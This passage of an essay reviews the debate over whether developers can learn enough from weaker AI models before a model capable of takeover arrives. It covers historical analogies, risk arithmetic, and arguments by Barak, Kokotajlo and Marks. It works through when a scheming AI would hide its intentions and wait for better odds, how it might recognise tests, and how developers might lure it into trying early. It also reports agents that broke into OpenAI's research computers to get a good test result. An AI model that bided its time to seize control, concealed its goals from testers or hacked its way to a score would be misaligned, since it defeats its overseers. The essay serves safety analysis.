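A reply to Barak's post described the gap as the difference between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if AI moves gradually from the first kind to the second, lessons from the first would still have to hold for the second. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book, similarly argues that the book's case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

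Gradual progress can still make the gap smaller. Suppose we could score an AI's abilities from 0 to 100, and takeover became possible at 80. If a developer went straight from a model at 50 to one at 90, its evidence about the dangerous model would come from a much weaker one. If each model were only 5 points above the last, the developer would have studied a model at 75 before building one at 80. The two would probably have similar minds, although only one could take over. So small steps reduce the risk that the AI has changed, but the developer still can't learn from them how it will respond to being able to take over.

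Barak thinks small steps also change Bob's story. There would be many generations of Bobs, working as interns, then junior employees, then managers, and perhaps later running a town and a province. For the end to come as a surprise, every generation would have to seem perfectly helpful until then. He finds it hard to believe that AIs which still made mistakes at other tasks would never slip up in hiding their intentions. That is plausible for AIs that have bad intentions early on, but less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until it discovers a real opportunity, because it would have had no bad intentions to hide before then.

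### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* uses two historical failures to show that serious people can learn a great deal beforehand and still not learn enough. NASA approved the Mars Observer mission in October 1984 and launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

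NASA had vacuum chambers for testing and experience from earlier probes, and it understood the physics and chemistry involved very well. Yudkowsky grants that this helped, since a less experienced team would have failed much sooner. But no earlier probe was exactly like this one, and tests on the ground couldn't reproduce the long flight.

We can't infer from one lost probe how often this kind of preparation fails. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. He also doubts that people need to understand a system completely to shape it. Windows is useful even though it has tens of millions of lines of code and experts still find unknown security holes in it. But Windows is a weaker comparison for a system that must not fail even once, because Microsoft fixes many of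 those holes after somebody finds them.

Some better evidence comes from cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies build from ready-made parts. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's post wrote that until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. The engineer credited most of the improvement to serious companies launching many copies of one design, and to newcomers buying components that had already flown. Builders learned a lot from earlier launches when the next satellite was nearly the same. Developers will likewise learn more from earlier AI models if each new model is like another copy of one satellite design than if it is like a new Mars mission.

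Yudkowsky's other example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. The French had learned from the First World War. They supplied the forts by underground railway, so an enemy couldn't easily cut them off, and even gave the soldiers air conditioning. But they defended the Ardennes forest lightly, because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would leave time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell.

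Yudkowsky thinks France's experience was part of the problem, because it left the generals confident in false beliefs. Some war games had suggested that Germany might succeed in the Ardennes, but the high command dismissed them. AI companies could make the same mistake if several releases went well for reasons that no longer applied to the next one.

A commenter objected that the story of the Maginot Line is partly a myth. Citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, the commenter explained that the Line was meant to push any German attack towards the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. The Line did that, and the army then lost the battle. The French plan still failed, but because of a wrong assumption about the rest of the front rather than a fault in the forts. In the same way, a safeguard on an AI could pass every test and work as designed, and people could still lose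 because of something outside it.

The example also depends on speed. As another commenter noted, the Line took years to build and the Germans needed days to get past it, so France couldn't correct its mistake during the invasion. France would have been in much less danger if the Germans had needed ten years to cross the forest. An AI disaster might develop slowly enough for governments to ban the training of more powerful models partway through.

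### Many tries inside one

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance to get its defences right, because French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times and the country won't fall when one soldier does. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. France could survive losing many soldiers and several battles, but not losing the war. In the same way, a company can survive mistakes in a hundred AI models and still get no second chance at the model that could take over.

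The charge of a fallacy of composition is fair against anyone who infers that the whole project is safe because each release so far has been survivable. Barak instead argues that developers solve a series of problems, each a little harder than the last, and that what they learn from the first ones helps with the next. One commenter told him that he was therefore accepting the need to carry lessons forward and arguing that people can do it. His argument depends on how similar the problems are, so the charge doesn't refute it.

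Practice on the parts is still useful when the whole is dangerous, and dismissing it would be the opposite mistake. An army gets only one chance at a war, however well it has trained, but generals still train their troops.

### Whether people can learn enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky suggests that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years to work on it. He worries that simple, reliable solutions often take decades to find. His example is the function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that carries the training signal badly through many layers. Much later they found that a far simpler function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical try with methods like the sigmoid, before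 they have found the simpler ones that work better.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI could well disempower humanity irreversibly, and that there might be no alarm that convinced everybody of the danger beforehand. But he accused Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. He thought people could learn a lot through ordinary research and trial and error.

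Carlsmith separates the same claims. People sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in less dangerous settings that are similar enough to the real one. Much of the fear about AI comes from the belief that such practice won't be possible, which has to be argued for separately. One reason to believe it is that AIs, unlike the Moon, might work against the people studying them.

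One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky doesn't claim people can learn nothing from earlier models, and illustrated the misunderstanding with a story. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob tells her that she is forgetting how useful sales are for paying it. Bob is right about sales, but he hasn't answered her question. Similarly, showing that people can learn something from earlier models doesn't settle whether they will learn enough, which is what matters for AI.

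This is a good reply to people who merely point out that experiments are useful. But other commenters noticed that it applies to Yudkowsky too. If everything depends on how much people learn from weaker models, the stories of Mars Observer and the Maginot Line can't settle the question, because they don't measure how much lessons from one AI model apply to the next.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. In a later comment under *Irretrievability*, he argued that each new level of ability brings some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially lower it. People can study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and have the AIs do safety research. How much this helps depends on the time available, how well people use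 it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has never properly addressed the best reasons for expecting this work to help.

Another commenter was sceptical of gradual testing and used nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose physicists worry that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, helps only if they can learn from the smaller tests how close the next one will come to disaster. They might know when to stop if they could measure the heat that would start such a fire, but they would learn very little about the largest bomb just by noting each time that the sky hadn't caught fire.

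Alignment researchers would therefore need something they can measure in safe models that changes before a model becomes dangerous. Barak proposes the tendency to act covertly. When he asked what evidence from today's AIs would change his critics' minds, one wanted to see almost no failures on tasks that models can already do. For example, models would almost never lie in their reasoning or delete a user's whole codebase. The critic argued that if current methods don't fully work in easy cases, there is little reason to expect them to work in harder ones.

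OpenAI measured a hundredfold fall in break-ins when it reran its hacking test. But if the rate had fallen from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, for example, a million runs would still include about 100 break-ins. People can usually recover from one agent's break-in, but they couldn't recover from even one successful takeover.

### First tries that are less than first

Kokotajlo, also commenting under Yudkowsky's post, suggested thinking about "first" and "critical" separately, and treating "first" as a matter of degree. Sending the first rocket into orbit counts as a first try even if its builders have flown many rockets in the atmosphere, whereas sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip hardly does.

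He expects an AI's first chance to take over to be quite far towards the new end of that range, partly because the developer may have changed many parts of the model at once. The AI may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. He compares this to a space capsule whose software has a variable that was 1 in every test and is 0 only when astronauts are aboard, and whose engineers can't read the code to see what the variable affects. Even an AI that wasn't trying to deceive anyone might change its mind, because thousands of copies working together could meet arguments that no test had included. This is somewhat like a car that runs well for a day in a workshop but might break down after ten years of dust and snow.

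Developers can therefore reduce the danger in two ways. They can make the try less new by testing very similar AIs in very realistic conditions, with methods that keep the AIs from noticing the test. Or they can make it less critical, so that a failure isn't final. Kokotajlo suggests several layers of monitoring, and paying AIs so that they have less to gain from a takeover. The second way is the most useful part of his argument for the comparison with a probe, because AI developers may be able to make a try less critical, while engineers can't bring Mars closer.

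His overall forecast is still grim. If people faced only one such try, with the usual overoptimism about their own projects, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. The chance of getting through two independent tries at those odds is (2/3)², or about 44%. He lowers this further because developers understand AI poorly, keep much of their work secret and race one another. He compares the race to crossing a city at an average of 80 miles an hour, which is much harder than at 30. He puts the chance of failure on the current path at 80% or 90%, but his estimate of doom is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

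These percentages are his judgement, not measurements, so readers who trust companies more will adjust them. But the point about speed holds even if the percentages are different. A company with a year between models can investigate a strange result, while one with only a week may have to ignore it or fall behind.

Another commenter asked whether better tools for reading a model's internal workings might help. A reply said that much of the writer's remaining hope lay in such tools, because they could catch a failure before it became critical. Somebody else asked what would happen next. If the company that caught the problem kept going to stay ahead of its rivals, it would only have postponed the disaster. Catching a bad model is valuable if the company or a government uses the time to change what it does.

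### When would an AI show itself?

Barak's argument also depends on failures becoming visible. Some AIs will make mistakes or chase a test score, and people will see the damage. An AI that wants to take over and can calculate when to try is a harder case.

Suppose that such an AI has a 10% chance of success today and expects a 95% chance later. It cares about nothing except taking over, and a failed attempt would end its chances. If the probability that it will still be running, with its goals unchanged, at the later date is s, waiting gives it a 0.95 × s chance of success. Waiting is better if

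0.95 × s > 0.10, which means s > 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%.

So the AI should wait even if its developer is more likely than not to replace it first. The table gives the break-even point for other chances of success today, with the later chance still at 95%.

| Chance of success today | Waiting is better if its chance of lasting is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1.1% |
| 10% | about 10.5% |
| 50% | about 52.6% |
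| 80% | about 84.2% |

The weakest AIs have the most reason to wait before making an attempt. An AI with a 1% chance of success today would try only if it were almost certain to be gone before its odds improved. As its odds improve, it needs a better chance of lasting to justify waiting longer. A calculating AI is therefore least likely to make the attempts that would be safest for people to witness, which makes early warnings less likely.

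Replacing models quickly can help people learn from earlier ones. If a developer retires or retrains its models every few months, a model with goals of its own may expect to lose its chance soon, and might try to take over while it is still weak. That would be dangerous, but people would probably survive it and learn something. The model would have no such reason to hurry if it would be just as happy for its successor to take over. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over, identify with later models and lie in wait for several generations, all at once. But one developer might train its models similarly enough for their goals to be alike.

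The number of copies matters too. Barak points out that many copies of a model would be running, so people might catch some of them trying even if all of them calculated correctly. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of trying too early, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Only some of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack, so copies of an AI don't always behave alike.

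Kokotajlo told Barak in 2025 that he didn't expect any AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre and get caught before an AI that could really succeed did so. The agents that got into OpenAI's own research computers in July 2026 are closer to Barak's prediction than to Kokotajlo's, although they were only trying to get a good test result.

Another reply to Barak argued that such an AI could be hard to study. Suppose an AI can hide its intentions reliably once its abilities reach 40 on the scale from 0 to 100, and takeover becomes possible at 80. If each model gains 5 points, the eight models from 40 to 75 would look well behaved whether or not they were. Researchers could study scheming only in models below 40, and their findings would have to hold at 80. If AIs could hide reliably only from 75, people would have many more chances to catch them.

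A developer might also tempt an AI into trying to take over early. One commenter worked through an example in which an AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and it will try at 23%. If the developer can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it tries on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. The developer would then have caught a scheming AI, but only by running an 18% risk of losing everything. If the AI waits until it believes its chance is 99%, the same trick makes it try when the true chance is 94%. The developer wouldn't know the threshold, would struggle to measure what the AI believed, and couldn't be sure it reasoned this way at all. The commenter doubted that the plan would work, and the example shows one reason why, since the trap is useful only if it makes the AI try while it is still weak.

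### How fast the risk has to fall

More critical tries may follow the first, and a long series is dangerous even if each try is fairly safe. If each release has an independent 1% risk of a failure that nobody survives, the chance of surviving 100 releases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough, and that a risk proportional to 1/k for the k-th release falls too slowly.

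For example, if the k-th release has a risk of 0.1/k, the first has a 10% risk, the second 5% and the tenth 1%. The chance of surviving 100 releases is then 59%, and it falls to 37% after 10,000. It approaches zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each release, the risks add up to only 20%, and the chance of survival settles near 81%.

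| Risk of the k-th release | Surviving 10 releases | Surviving 100 | Surviving 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each time | 90% | 37% | almost zero |
| 0.1/k | 74% | 59% | 37% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Over ten releases, the constant 1% is the safest of the three, since the others start at 10%. How fast the risk falls matters more in a longer series. If the risk at release k is 0.1/k, the chance of survival halves only when the number of releases grows about a thousandfold, so in a series that ends after a few dozen dangerous models, the first few pose a much greater danger than the later ones.

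We can't simply infer the risk of dangerous models from past releases. If every release carried the same risk, surviving 100 of them would be good evidence that the risk per release was below 3%, because at 3% or more the chance of surviving all 100 would be less than 5%. But if none of those models could have taken over, people would have survived them however badly aligned they were. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes, and nobody can see where it is. Counting the rungs already climbed doesn't help to find the top one. Studying how each model fails might help, which is why Barak thinks the comparison is wrong.

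Marks expects the dangerous series to end after a limited number of rounds, because either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem to AIs that can deal with it from then on. Many people who are hopeful about AI rely on something like the second outcome, in which AIs only slightly better than human researchers work out how to align much stronger ones. If that succeeds, earlier models will have helped by doing alignment research as well as through what people learned from them.

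There are two serious objections to relying on AI to solve alignment. AI may get good at making AI more powerful before it gets good at alignment, so companies would have to hold off on building more powerful systems while the alignment work caught up. And an AI good enough to solve alignment might already need to be well aligned for people to trust its answer. People could check parts of the work, as they can check a proof they couldn't have found themselves, but an answer about how a superintelligence will behave may be harder to check than a proof.

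It is also unclear what would count as the critical try in such a handover. One commenter offered three possibilities: the whole handover, the moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence they eventually build. If the AIs doing the research could already take over together, people would have to decide whether to trust them before seeing whether their solution worked.
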